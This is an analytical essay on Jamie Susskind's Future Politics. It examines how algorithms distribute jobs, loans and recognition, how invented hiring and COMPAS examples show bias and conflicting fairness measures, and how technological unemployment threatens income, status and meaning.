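# Jamie Susskind's Future Politics on algorithms, work and the distribution of wealth

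## How do algorithms share out goods and social standing?

*Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech* (Oxford University Press, 2018) is a book of political theory by Jamie Susskind, a British barrister at Littleton Chambers. In it Susskind asks how digital technology will change power, liberty, democracy and justice. He graduated from Magdalen College, Oxford, and has been a fellow at Harvard and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the Bennett School's short biography, *Jamie Susskind*. His father and brother had already written a book together on technology's effect on work, *The Future of the Professions*, as Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, noted in his Irish Times review of *Future Politics*.

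In the first of the book's six parts, Susskind describes the "digital lifeworld", his name for a society in which capable digital systems are everywhere and record most of life as data. The next four parts cover power, liberty, democracy and justice, and the last covers remedies. The fifth part, "Future Justice" (pages 257 to 344 in the contents list on CommBox's *Future Politics* page), has chapters on algorithms that distribute goods, algorithms that grant or deny recognition, algorithmic injustice, technological unemployment and the concentration of wealth. An algorithm here is a set of instructions, written by people or learned from data, that turns inputs into a decision, a score or a ranking.

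### The premise about power

Susskind's account of justice depends on his earlier claim that those who control the most powerful technologies will increasingly control everyone else. He defines power as the ability to get other people, reliably and across many matters, to do significant things they would not otherwise have done, or to refrain from things they would have done. People have power to the extent that they have this ability. Thwaite (2019), in *Literature Review*, a survey of books on technology and democracy, cites page 92 for the definition.

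In the Carnegie Council podcast *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), Susskind describes three ways technology gives this capacity to those who control it. The first is force. A law against speeding threatens the driver with a fine, while a self-driving car that cannot exceed the limit removes the option of speeding. The second is scrutiny. People who know a device is recording them behave more carefully, and the record makes them easier to influence. The third is control of perception, since whoever filters the news and search results affects what people think about at all.

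This definition of power is broad enough to cover newspaper editors, landlords and employers before computers, so the premise depends on the word "increasingly", which is a forecast. The chapters on justice need only a more modest version. If a formula determines who gets a job, whoever writes the formula has power over the applicants, even if the larger forecast is wrong.

### Who gets what, and who is respected

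Susskind writes that "distribution and recognition are the substance of social justice", a line Donohoe quoted in The Irish Times, and he expects people to increasingly entrust both to code. Justice in distribution means sharing goods such as jobs, credit, housing and wealth fairly. Justice in recognition means treating people's standing fairly, so that nobody suffers contempt, neglect or a low rank without good reason.

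Philosophers had studied both distribution and recognition long before Susskind. The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity for jobs and offices, and inequalities of income and wealth only where these most benefit the worst-off. Work on recognition comes from a different tradition. The German philosopher Axel Honneth argued in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992) that people gain a sense of their own worth from the regard of others, in the form of love in the family, rights in law, and esteem in work and public life. On his account, people are injured when others withhold that regard, even if they lose no money.

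Honneth went further and treated disputes over pay as fundamentally about the market's failure to recognize what workers contribute. Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher, disagreed. Markets can ruin people whom everyone esteems, so she kept distribution and recognition apart and held that people need both to take part in social life as equals. Susskind likewise separates the two, giving each its own chapter. On Fraser's view, someone whom software has screened out of a job may have two complaints, rather than the single underlying one Honneth would see, and an employer could remedy one without remedying the other.

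### One job application

Suppose a payroll clerk and 199 other people apply online for a job at a hospital. The hospital uses an applicant tracking system, software that stores and sorts applications. According to Abdel-Halim's *12 Ways to Optimize Your Resume for Applicant Tracking Systems* (2012), such software usually extracts the information from each résumé into a database, scores it by how well it matches the job, and ranks the candidates.

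Suppose the hospital awards up to 40 points for required skills, six points for each year of experience up to a maximum of 30, and 30 points for having held the same job title. The clerk lists four of the five skills on her résumé, which earns 32 points, and five years of experience, which earns 30. Her last employer called her a "wages officer", so she gets nothing for the title and her total is 62. The recruiter has time to read 56 applications, sees that 56 people scored 60 or more, and sets the cut-off at 60. The clerk passes, and the recruiter then reads her résumé and decides whether to interview her.

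Now suppose she had typed her dates of employment into a table and the software could not read it. Her experience would count as zero, her total would drop to 32, and nobody at the hospital would look at her application. Real systems have failed this way. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) warned that an ideal candidate could lose out because the software could not read part of the résumé, such as work experience.

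People made nearly every choice in this sequence. Someone at the hospital picked the skills, the weights and the cut-off. Distribution by algorithm is odd because, in the second version, nobody made a decision about the clerk. A recruiter reading the résumé would have seen at once that a wages officer does payroll. *How to survive in a world run by machines*, Rogan's (2019) review of the book for the New Statesman, describes the general worry that engineers often lose the flexibility of everyday rules when they translate them into code.

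### The 72 percent figure

Susskind told the Carnegie Council in September 2018 that 72 percent of résumés are never seen by a human, but he gave no source. The figure was already circulating widely. *Hiring Algorithms Are Not Neutral* (Mann and O'Neil, 2016), a Harvard Business Review article, used it to show how efficient screening software could be. The campaign group Privacy International repeated it as an estimate, "as many as 72%", in *Automated systems determine who qualifies for employment*.

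O'Neil's figure traces back to a 2012 article on the news site Mashable by Abdel-Halim, who cited no study for it. Abdel-Halim was a co-founder of Resunate, a company whose product tailored résumés to get past this kind of software. Fortune thought a similar figure, 75 percent, probably came from Preptel, a firm that sold services to job seekers. Both companies stood to gain if job seekers feared the software.

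The rebuttals have a commercial interest behind them too. HiringThing, which sells applicant tracking software, says in *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants* that human resources experts have debunked the 75 percent claim, and that such systems do not reject anyone on their own but sort and filter by criteria that people set. That may well be right, but applications can still go unread. According to Privacy International, the human resources department sets the threshold and then reviews only the top matches. Both descriptions fit the hospital, where a person chose the cut-off and 144 of the 200 applications (72 percent) went unread, whether one says that the software or the recruiter rejected them.

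The 72 percent is best treated as a marketing figure of unknown accuracy. Susskind's description of the mechanism does not depend on it, but his remark that society already trusts algorithms with all kinds of important decisions requires some evidence of how widespread the practice is, which this figure cannot provide.

### Loans, housing and insurance

Besides work, Susskind lists loans, housing and insurance among these goods in the passage The Irish Times quoted, and he mentions mortgages in interviews. The process is much the same for all of them. Data are turned into a score, and the decision depends on whether the score meets a threshold. A lender or an insurer can also use the score to set a price.

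Insurance shows how much a price can redistribute. Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers, of whom 90 will cost it £200 a year each on average and ten will cost it £1,200. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone £300 to break even. A score that separates the two groups lets it charge £200 and £1,200 instead, so that every premium matches the risk. The 90 then save £100 each and the ten pay £900 more each, which moves £9,000 a year in costs from the larger group to the smaller one. Better prediction doesn't settle whether this is fairer. That probably depends on whether the ten drive recklessly or just live beside a dangerous junction.

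### Ranking, filtering and the nightclub door

According to the publisher's blurb, printed for the Hay Festival's *Jamie Susskind talks to Katya Adler*, algorithms will also sort people into "hierarchies of status and esteem". Ranking does this openly, as when strangers use a driver's star rating or a seller's reviews to decide how much regard to give someone before they meet. Filtering does it by omission, since a person whose posts or profile the software places on the tenth page goes mostly unnoticed. Rogan connects this power over how neighbours and trading partners see a person with the Chinese authorities' plans for a social credit system, which would combine financial data with records of crime and civic infringements. As Thwaite summarises the book, forgetting used to be the norm, but digital devices have made remembering the norm instead, so an old failure can go on counting against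 someone.

A nightclub could use a camera and software to score the attractiveness of each person in the queue, with an automatic door that stays shut for anyone who scores too low. A rejected guest would lose little in material terms, only an evening out. The greater harm would be having her face judged unattractive in front of her friends.

The two harms can occur separately. If the owner also ran an equally good club next door and gave free entry there to everyone the camera turned away, the rejected guests would be materially no worse off than the people inside, and might even be slightly better off. But they would still have been told that they were too ugly for the first club. A lottery at the door could turn away just as many people without insulting any of them.

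Being turned away by a camera can be an insult, even though the camera has no opinion of anybody. The owner chose to sort guests by looks, the software was trained on somebody's ratings of attractiveness, and the friends in the queue understand what being refused means. The objection that an insult needs a person to deliver it has some force, since people do seem to mind a vending machine's refusal less than a shopkeeper's. Fraser's account handles the case more easily than Honneth's. She locates misrecognition in institutions that treat some people as lesser participants in social life, which an institution can do whether or not anyone there feels contempt.

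### Is any of this new?

Doormen judged faces long before cameras were used to do it, and employers have always thrown away applications unread. A housing officer with a points table does roughly what the hospital's software does. Rogan makes this objection to the whole book, asking whether the dangers to liberty that Susskind calls unprecedented simply extend the bureaucratisation that the sociologist Max Weber lamented a century ago. E-International Relations' review of *Future Politics* makes a related criticism, that Susskind emphasises emerging technology so much that he discounts economic and political changes already under way.

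Farrell and Fourcade, in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, offer a closer comparison with bureaucracies and markets. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, classifies people as a bureaucracy does, but into different categories. It also allocates things and adjusts itself as a market does, but without relying on prices for feedback. A council has to vote to change its points table, and a price changes when buyers go elsewhere. A learned score can change whenever new data comes in, and the people it sorts supply much of that data unintentionally.

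Susskind's own answer rests partly on who is in charge. In the Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), he said that the power to set rules, gather data and filter information now lies largely with technology firms. He added that outsiders often cannot tell what a firm's rules are, whereas laws are open to public scrutiny and change. Thwaite, summarising the book, adds that citizens cannot vote a firm out and that firms exist to benefit their owners. Susskind also objects to the secrecy of commercial "black boxes" and suggests independent audits. He points to scale as well, since algorithms are taking over more decisions in more areas of life.

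For jobs and loans, secrecy and private control look like the weaker grounds. A bank manager in 1960 also worked for a private company and could refuse a loan without much explanation. An inspector could at least test a scoring formula. Scale is harder to dismiss. Suppose the payroll clerk applies to ten hospitals, each with its own recruiter who has an even chance of overlooking her. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook her is one in 1,024. If all ten hospitals use the same software with the same settings, and it has an even chance of misreading her résumé, the chance that all ten overlook her is one in two.

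Secrecy matters again at that point, because she cannot correct a fault that nobody will show her. How often people end up in her position depends on how many employers share both the software and the settings. HiringThing observes that each employer defines its own criteria. That is some reassurance about the settings, but less about the table of dates, because the same software would misread it at every hospital.

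## What makes an algorithm's decision unjust?

The payroll clerk was unlucky that the software could not read a table of dates, but it would have failed anyone who laid out a résumé that way. In most of Susskind's examples of algorithmic injustice, the harm falls mainly on people of one race, sex or sexuality. In *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, a Democracy Paradox interview about his later book, *The Digital Republic*, he describes two ways this can happen. The data may leave people out, or they may cover everyone well enough but record a prejudice that people already hold.

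### Missing faces and recorded prejudice

His usual example of missing data is face recognition. A system trained only on white faces will recognize people of colour poorly. Boston Review's essay on *Future Politics* retells a case from the book, in which software trained on white faces rejected an Asian man's passport photograph because it classified his eyes as closed. The rejection was a matter of distribution because it obstructed his passport application, and also of recognition because it treated an ordinary face as faulty.

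A representative set of photographs might not have helped him. If a group makes up two percent of a population, a representative set of 10,000 photographs contains 200 of its members, which may be too few for the software to work equally well on them. More pictures may not be enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, researchers traced some of face recognition's trouble with women to the use of celebrity photographs. Female celebrities wear more makeup than other women, so the software came to treat makeup as a sign of being female, and adding more actresses would not have corrected this.

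Google's autocomplete shows the other problem, which is that software can reproduce its users' prejudices. At one time it completed "why do gay guys" with "have weird voices", and other suggestions were antisemitic. Susskind doesn't think the engineers held these views. The software predicted what a user would type from what earlier users had typed, so a larger sample of searches would only have recorded the prejudice more accurately.

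### An invented example with 200 applicants

Suppose a firm received applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, all equally qualified. Its managers preferred group A and hired 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. A developer now trains a model to predict, from an application, whether the firm would have hired the person. To prevent discrimination, she deletes the column that records each applicant's group but leaves the postcode in.

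Ninety of group A live in the north of the town and ten in the south, and for group B it is the other way round. If the managers' preference was the same in both districts, they hired 57 of the 100 northerners (54 from A and three from B) and 33 of the 100 southerners (six from A and 27 from B). Since qualifications don't differ, postcode is the only remaining predictor of who got a job. The model therefore gives every northerner a score of 57 and every southerner a score of 33.

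The next year 200 similar people apply for 90 jobs. If the firm fills the jobs in proportion to the scores, choosing 57 northerners and 33 southerners at random, it will hire about 55 people from A and 35 from B, which preserves most of the old gap. But a firm is more likely to rank the applicants by score and hire from the top, in which case all 90 jobs go to northerners, about 81 of them from A and nine from B. The managers had favoured group A by two to one, and the firm now favours it by nine to one, using software that holds no record of anyone's group. Susskind says that machine learning systems often amplify society's biases, and in this case the bias grows because the firm hires from the top of the ranking.

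The model's forecasts are accurate in that the managers did hire 57 percent of northerners. The developer wanted to know who would do the job well, but she mistakenly had the model predict whom the firm would have hired.

Deleting the column often fails because the permitted data contain the forbidden information in another form. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach 2021) calls this redundant encoding. In one of its examples, a model could use average temperature as a stand-in for race. American lenders once refused loans across whole Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and those neighbourhoods are now hotter than others because they have more paving and fewer trees. Deleting the column also makes it hard for the firm to discover that it hired 81 people from one group and nine from the other.

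### Rules that use an accurate correlation

Some of the decisions Susskind describes could seem unjust even if the data contained no prejudice. Facebook patented a system for judging a person's creditworthiness by that of their friends. People with Hotmail addresses are apparently twice as likely to crash their cars, and an insurer could charge them more. Susskind observes that some people would follow the statistics, while others would say that an email address should not affect access to something as important as insurance. Existing discrimination law offers little protection in either case, since neither a person's friends nor their email provider is a protected characteristic.

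The Facebook rule seems worse than the email rule, because a driver can change email provider in five minutes, but a borrower whose friends are poor can improve her score only by dropping them. Creel and Hellman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that an arbitrary score is not a moral concern in itself but can become one when it shuts somebody out everywhere. Shared software could do this to the clerk if all ten hospitals used it.

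### Can the injustice be traced to people?

Susskind attributes most algorithmic injustice to people's actions and decisions, in a line from the book that Boston Review quotes. The passport case fits this well, because people assembled the photographs and released the software without testing it properly on Asian faces. In a talk at the NEXT19 conference, Susskind also called software engineers' lack of racial and gender diversity a limitation.

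Autocomplete is a harder case, because thousands of people typed the searches behind a suggestion and none of them chose to publish it. In *Algorithmic Microaggressions*, McClure and Wald (2022) nonetheless hold the company responsible for the slights its algorithms inflict on marginalized groups. That seems right, at least once the company knows about a suggestion, since the company can remove it and the people who searched cannot.

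The claim is least helpful where the data are accurate and nobody now involved is prejudiced. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts defaults reliably. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others, a couple, live in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools. All three are poor credit risks, and so is a fourth applicant who has faced no such disadvantage. The lender rejects all four. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this procedure is unjust even by the old rule that like cases deserve like treatment. The cases are not alike, because injustice explains why the first three applicants are poor risks but not why the fourth is.

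People drew the redlining maps, as Susskind could point out, but many of them are dead, and tracing the injustice to them doesn't settle what a lender owes the couple today. It may not owe them a loan, since a mortgage they cannot repay could leave them worse off. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing the algorithm. Susskind's claim works better as a reply to anyone who blames "the algorithm" than as an account of where the injustice lies.

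*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a narrower test, which asks whether the data would still be evidence in a world without structural injustice. It compares a camera-based system with software that assigns police patrols using historical crime data. Both track crime, and both make errors that fall unevenly on different groups, but only the historical data depend on structural injustice for their value as evidence. In the invented firm, postcode fails this test because an applicant's address would have predicted nothing if the managers had never preferred group A. The single mother's employment gaps probably pass it, since an interrupted income would make repayment less likely in a just society too. The test may well therefore lead to a different conclusion about her case from Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's.

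### Neutrality, and who decides

Reader (2020), in *Review of ‘Future Politics’*, takes the book's consistent message to be that digital technologies are never neutral tools. In Marketplace's *An argument for algorithms that reflect our highest ideals*, Susskind makes the different point that a system can be neutral in one sense and still unjust. His example is a search engine that offers criminal background checks whenever someone looks up a name that sounds African-American. Latanya Sweeney documented this problem in 2013, finding that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 percent more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return a result about an arrest record.

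Susskind grants that many earlier users may have clicked on such results. An engine that counted every click equally would be neutral between users but would pass their racism on to the next person. He asks why anyone would build that "rather than one which actively counters it". Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reach a similar conclusion about decisions that ignore race. When people start from unequal positions, such decisions will probably have unequal effects, and they may also insult people by implying that the injustice they have experienced is not real.

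Neutrality is poorly understood. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, says that philosophers have written a great deal about fairness but have largely neglected neutrality. He opens with Foundem, a British comparison-shopping site that fell from Google's top three results to far down the list after Google changed its algorithm in June 2006. It is not obvious what a neutral ranking would have been, because a search engine has to put something first. Susskind's argument doesn't depend on settling this, since it requires only that treating data equally can perpetuate an injustice.

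Molly Wood, who interviewed Susskind for Marketplace, objected that better algorithms require value judgments, that people no longer agree on much, and that somebody has to decide. Susskind agreed that values have always been contested. He said people have struggled over thousands of years for some oversight of those who make the decisions, or at least some transparency about them. He looked forward to a time when the public could debate the politics of Google's algorithm in good faith, which it cannot do while most of the algorithm is secret.

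Wood asked who decides, but Susskind answered that everyone should be able to see and dispute what has been decided. Until they can, designers who counter prejudice on their own initiative are using the same private power that he objects to elsewhere. Boston Review gives the example of Google employees who, after President Trump's travel ban, considered changing search functions to direct users to pro-immigration organizations. The reviewer shared their politics but still thought that so much influence in one company was a challenge for democracy.

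The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises the same difficulty in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), where he discusses how Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it had looked only at efficiency and cost, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying area. Narayanan considers this unjust, and thinks that democratic politics, in the broad sense of public argument, has to settle how far Amazon should make up for centuries of discrimination. He adds that redistribution is unpopular in the United States. The open debate Susskind wants could therefore end with the public choosing to leave the disparity alone.

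### Fairness measures that conflict

Even people who agree that an algorithm should treat two groups fairly may want incompatible things. The best-known case is COMPAS, software that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The software was fair by the measure its defenders used, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

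Both statements can be true. In an invented example, 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. In both groups, 60 percent of the defendants the software flags reoffend, as do 20 percent of those it doesn't flag, so a flag indicates the same risk in either group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 45 | 15 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
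| Not flagged, but reoffend | 5 | 15 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 20 | 60 |

In the first group, the software flags 30 of the 50 people who will not reoffend, or 60 percent. In the second, it flags 10 of 70, or about 14 percent. Soon after ProPublica's article, computer scientists proved that no tool can equalize both the meaning of a score and the rates of error across groups, except in the highly unusual cases where the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

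The proof weakens Susskind's argument less than it might seem to. The 200 job applicants were equally qualified, so it would be mathematically possible for the firm to treat the two groups equally on both measures. The measures conflict when groups actually differ in whatever the software predicts, and people then have to decide which error matters more. That probably depends on how the software is used, since wrongly flagging someone is much more serious if it leads to jail than if it leads to an offer of help.

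### Audits

In a 2018 Carnegie Council podcast, Susskind discussed algorithmic audits, in which a trusted third party inspects an algorithm and reports whether it meets a standard. The auditor doesn't publish how the algorithm works, so the firm keeps its trade secret. Susskind compared the result to a Kitemark, the British quality mark. He placed audits on a spectrum of policies that extends to full transparency, under which anyone could find out how Google's algorithm works.

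An auditor needs to know which standard to apply, since COMPAS would have passed one and failed another. The book does not go far into such details. Susskind concedes that it "isn't intended to offer specific regulatory proposals", and he calls for transparency without explaining how to make a system transparent when it is too complex for people to follow. It is also unclear how national governments would enforce his remedies against firms that operate across borders.

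Hiring software is already audited, with discouraging results. Narayanan reports that vendors of screening software advertise passing bias audits, but that as far as he knows none has let independent auditors check whether its product can predict who will do a job well. A lottery that picked 45 people from each of the two groups would also pass a bias audit. Journalists who tested one video interview tool found that the same candidate scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan thinks such tools harm candidates even when they treat all groups alike, because it is demeaning to have to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a high score.

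### Opacity and discrimination law

Susskind's later proposals are more definite. In the Democracy Paradox interview he describes two layers of opacity. Firms keep their code and data secret, and even an inspector with full access might not be able to explain a particular decision, because a learned model may combine a vast number of data points with subtle weightings. He concludes that opacity should never be a defence. He says that under current law the person who alleges discrimination generally has to prove it, which is very difficult when she cannot see how the system works. He would shift the burden to the firm once she makes a credible allegation, and the firm would lose if it could not show that its system complies with the law.

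She could support the allegation with results. Susskind suggests comparing how many people of each racial group apply and how many succeed, which requires no access to the code. In the invented firm, the figures of 81 and nine would be hard to explain away. Susskind would also give regulators power to investigate and test systems, require licences for some products, and give senior people in the industry personal duties like those of doctors and lawyers.

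Even if the burden shifted, a court would still have to decide what counts as discrimination, which is difficult with postcodes. On one account, a trait is a proxy for race if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with race. The invented firm's postcodes meet that definition, but real ones usually don't, because they also reflect income. On another account, a trait is a proxy if past injustice explains the correlation, which would cover many real postcodes. American courts have been cautious about treating traits as proxies. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, although almost all veterans were men, partly because the non-veterans included both men and women. The firm could try a similar argument, since both districts of the invented town contain both racial groups.

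The European Union's AI Act takes what Narayanan calls a comprehensive approach to accountability for "high-risk" systems. Writing in August 2025, he thought it too early to tell whether the law would work or whether firms would comply only superficially. He is particularly concerned about explanations and appeals for individuals, which firms resist because they require staff and so reduce the savings from automation. The payroll clerk also needs an appeal. She has no discrimination claim, because the software would misread a table of dates from anyone, but a person at the hospital could correct the mistake in a few minutes.

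## What would people lose if there were too little paid work?

The example of the payroll clerk has so far assumed that there is a job to apply for. In chapter 17 of *Future Politics*, Jamie Susskind predicts that increasingly capable systems will eliminate jobs "almost en masse", as E-International Relations puts it. He told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that digital systems could do a growing number of things as well as people or better, from lip-reading to playing go, and that he did not expect the trend to slow.

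Besides making this forecast, Susskind asks a moral question about what a society should do for people who cannot find paid work because machines do it. The question would matter even if the forecast were wrong, since a town that loses its only large factory already faces it on a small scale. People who expect mass unemployment may still disagree about whether the state should create jobs or pay people to live without them.

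Jamie's chapter is only 18 pages long, according to CommBox's contents list. His brother Daniel, an economist, has written a book on the subject, *A World Without Work* (2020), which explains much more fully how a shortage of work could arise.

### The work paradigm

Future Politics uses the term "work paradigm" for the assumption that people should get their income, status and meaning from employment. A good job provides all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but people often get one without the others. A retired clerk with a full pension has an income without a job. Volunteer lifeboat crews have high status but no wage, and someone who sorts parcels at night may get little from the job besides a wage.

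Income is the easiest of the three to replace, because money is equally useful whoever pays it. It is also the most urgent, because a job is most people's only source of income, as Daniel told Fitch in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog. He regards technological unemployment as an extreme form of existing inequality, in which the labour market pays some people nothing. According to getAbstract's summary of Jamie's book, he argues that automation will create enough prosperity for governments to expand their safety nets. But the people who own the machines might not agree to pay for this.

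Status is harder to replace than income, because it depends on what other people think. A government that pays the clerk £1,500 a month cannot make her neighbours respect her. Some people already gain respect from unpaid roles, such as serving as a magistrate in England or coaching a children's football team. A society with little paid work might value such roles more.

A partial loss of work could hurt the status of people without jobs more than a nearly complete one. If one adult in ten is out of work, the other nine may suspect that he is lazy, but nobody would have much reason to think so if nine in ten were out of work. Retired people mostly escape this suspicion because everyone expects them to have stopped working.

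Meaning varies most from person to person, and plenty of jobs provide little of it. Free time does not automatically provide it either. In the early 1930s the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. They had also lost most of their income, so Marienthal is weak evidence about what people would do with free time and enough money. Retirement is probably better evidence, and many retired people seem to manage well.

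Reviewing Daniel's book in the New Statesman, Seldon complained that it asks what will replace the dignity of work but "falls short on answers". Seldon himself suggests family, adult education, the arts and sport, among other things. The review in E-International Relations suggests politics, because people might see themselves less as economic creatures and more as citizens as the work paradigm breaks down. This would suit Jamie, who wants citizens to take a larger part in governing technology. However, people with free time have not always spent it on public affairs.

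### Guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes

One response would be a legal right to work, with the state employing anyone who cannot find a job. This would restore the clerk's income, but its effect on status and meaning would depend on whether anyone needed her work. Suppose software could run a hospital's payroll for £2,000 a year and the state paid her £25,000 to do it by hand. The staff would get the same payslips either way, and £23,000 of her salary would in effect be a benefit that she had to work full time to receive. She might still prefer this to a benefit without the work, but she would know that the hospital didn't need her.

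A right to work would make more sense for jobs that people want a human being to do. Daniel gives the example of diners at fine restaurants who felt short-changed when they learned that their coffee came from a capsule machine, although people struggle to tell the difference in blind tests. The diners were paying partly for the barista's craft. He thinks the same may be true of teaching and bedside care in hospitals, where human involvement matters far more. The state could hire many more people for such work, and the work would really be useful.

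A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, would replace lost income but do little directly about the other two losses. It might help indirectly, since someone who doesn't have to look for a job has time to coach football. But it could also mark its recipients as people who take without contributing.

Daniel addresses this last problem in his April 2026 Gresham College lecture, also called *A World Without Work*. He separates the problem of distribution (how to share out prosperity) from the problem of contribution (how people can add to the collective pot once their work and taxes no longer do so). His book proposes a conditional basic income, which would require people without paid jobs to contribute in other ways, such as caring for relatives, volunteering or making art. The clerk could then tell her neighbours what she does for her money, which might restore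 some of her status as well as her income.

But somebody would have to decide which activities meet the condition and check that people do them. A council that paid the clerk to look after her father but not to learn the cello would be ranking ways of life, and if it used software to score people's contributions, it would face every problem with the hospital's scoring formula again. The state would also have to decide what to do about people who don't meet the condition. Stopping their payments would take away the income that the scheme was supposed to protect, but if the payments continued, people would have little reason to meet the condition.

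Jamie Susskind's most radical suggestion is that society may have to give up the work paradigm altogether. This would address status and meaning directly, since nobody would look down on the clerk for lacking a job if nobody expected her to have one. She would still need an income, so the change would have to come with some form of basic income. Governments have less power to bring about this response than the others, because Parliament can legislate for payments but not for how much people care about one another's jobs. Schools might have some influence if they stopped treating education mainly as preparation for employment.

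### How there could be too little work

John Maynard Keynes coined the term "technological unemployment" in an essay he published in a 1931 collection. He meant unemployment caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Daniel Susskind (2026) observes in *Work, Out of Reach* that Keynes said almost nothing about why new uses might fail to appear.

Daniel's own explanation in *The Economics of Work and Technology* (2025) starts from two opposing effects. Machines substitute for people at some tasks, which reduces the demand for labour. They also complement people, which increases the demand for their work at tasks that have not been automated.

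Whether automation reduces the number of jobs depends on how far extra demand makes up for the labour saved. Suppose a payroll bureau employs ten clerks for 40 hours a week each. It has 50 clients, and each client takes up eight hours a week, four for calculating pay and four for answering employees' questions. The bureau then buys software that does all the calculating. Its 50 clients now need only 200 hours of work a week, which is enough for five clerks. But the bureau's costs have fallen, so it can cut its prices. If this attracts another 50 clients, all ten clerks keep their jobs, and if the total reaches 120, the bureau hires two more.

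Even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall, some people may be unable or unwilling to take the new ones. Daniel calls this frictional technological unemployment. People may lack the skills for the available work, live in the wrong place for it, or refuse it because it conflicts with their identity. A clerk who lost her job at the bureau could face any of these problems if the only vacancies were for care workers in another city. Daniel expects this type of unemployment to matter most now and in the medium term.

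In the structural type, there are too few jobs for everyone who wants one. Daniel accepts that the distinction matters little to the clerk, who is out of work either way, but it matters a great deal to a government. Retraining and help with moving house could get her into a vacant job, but when there are too few jobs, these policies mainly change who is unemployed.

Structural unemployment would require machines to take over the work that complements them. Economists long thought this unlikely because they believed a programmer had to write down the rules for a task before a machine could do it, so tasks requiring judgment or dexterity were safe from automation. This fitted the evidence from the late twentieth century, when employment grew in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrank in the middle, where the routine work was. Jamie describes a similar pattern in a passage quoted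 in one reader's notes on *Future Politics*.

The belief about rules turned out to be wrong. Researchers at Stanford built a system that judged whether a skin blemish was cancerous as accurately as leading dermatologists. It had found patterns in 129,450 earlier cases, and no doctor had to explain how to make the diagnosis.

Daniel's *Technological Unemployment* (2021), a chapter for a handbook on AI governance, says some of the old optimism remains in newer economic models. These models allow machines to take over any existing task, but they commonly assume that people will be better at whatever new tasks appear. If the payroll bureau's software could also answer questions, the bureau could take on 1,000 clients without hiring anyone. Demand would have grown twentyfold, but the software would do all the extra work. Daniel's real example is British farming. Its output has grown almost fivefold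 in 150 years while employment has fallen, according to strategy+business' *A brave new workless world*.

### Why earlier fears proved wrong

Farming also supports the other side, because the people who left the land found work elsewhere. Daniel concedes that there has been enough work for about three centuries, and that any shortages were not caused by technology. HRM's *What would a world without work actually look like?* reports that most economists now think technological unemployment causes no permanent net loss of jobs. In each period, people could see which jobs were disappearing but could not name the ones that would replace them. A farm labourer in 1850 could not have predicted the payroll clerk. Nobody can name the jobs of 2060 either, but that is poor evidence that there won't be any.

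The economist David Autor illustrates the complementing effect with bank tellers. Cash machines took over part of their work, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Chace, in *Technological unemployment and economists*, thinks this account is almost certainly untrue and that financial deregulation explains the new branches. If so, tellers are a bad example, but the general record does not depend on them.

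Daniel replies that the record comes from a time when people were still the best available means of doing the remaining tasks. He borrows a comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who feared that computers would do to workers what cars and tractors had done to horses. The early railways created work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. Anyone who concluded from this that horses would always be in demand would have been wrong within a few decades.

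Unlike horses, people are customers as well as workers, and they may go on wanting other people to teach them or pour their coffee. It is hard to know whether such preferences could employ most adults. The comparison shows that a long run of steady demand can end, but not when. Daniel's confidence that there will be too little work seems to vary. In the introduction to his 2020 book, on Macmillan's website, he asks whether there will be enough work for everyone in the twenty-first century and answers "no". In the April 2026 lecture, he argues only that structural unemployment is possible.

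### What employment records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for early effects of generative AI on employment, using records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed the workers until July 2025 and compared occupations by how much of their work generative AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was largely absent where they use it as an aid.

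The 13 percent figure accounts for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze would not explain it. Something that hit junior programmers in particular could explain it, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The result held when the researchers left out technology firms, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

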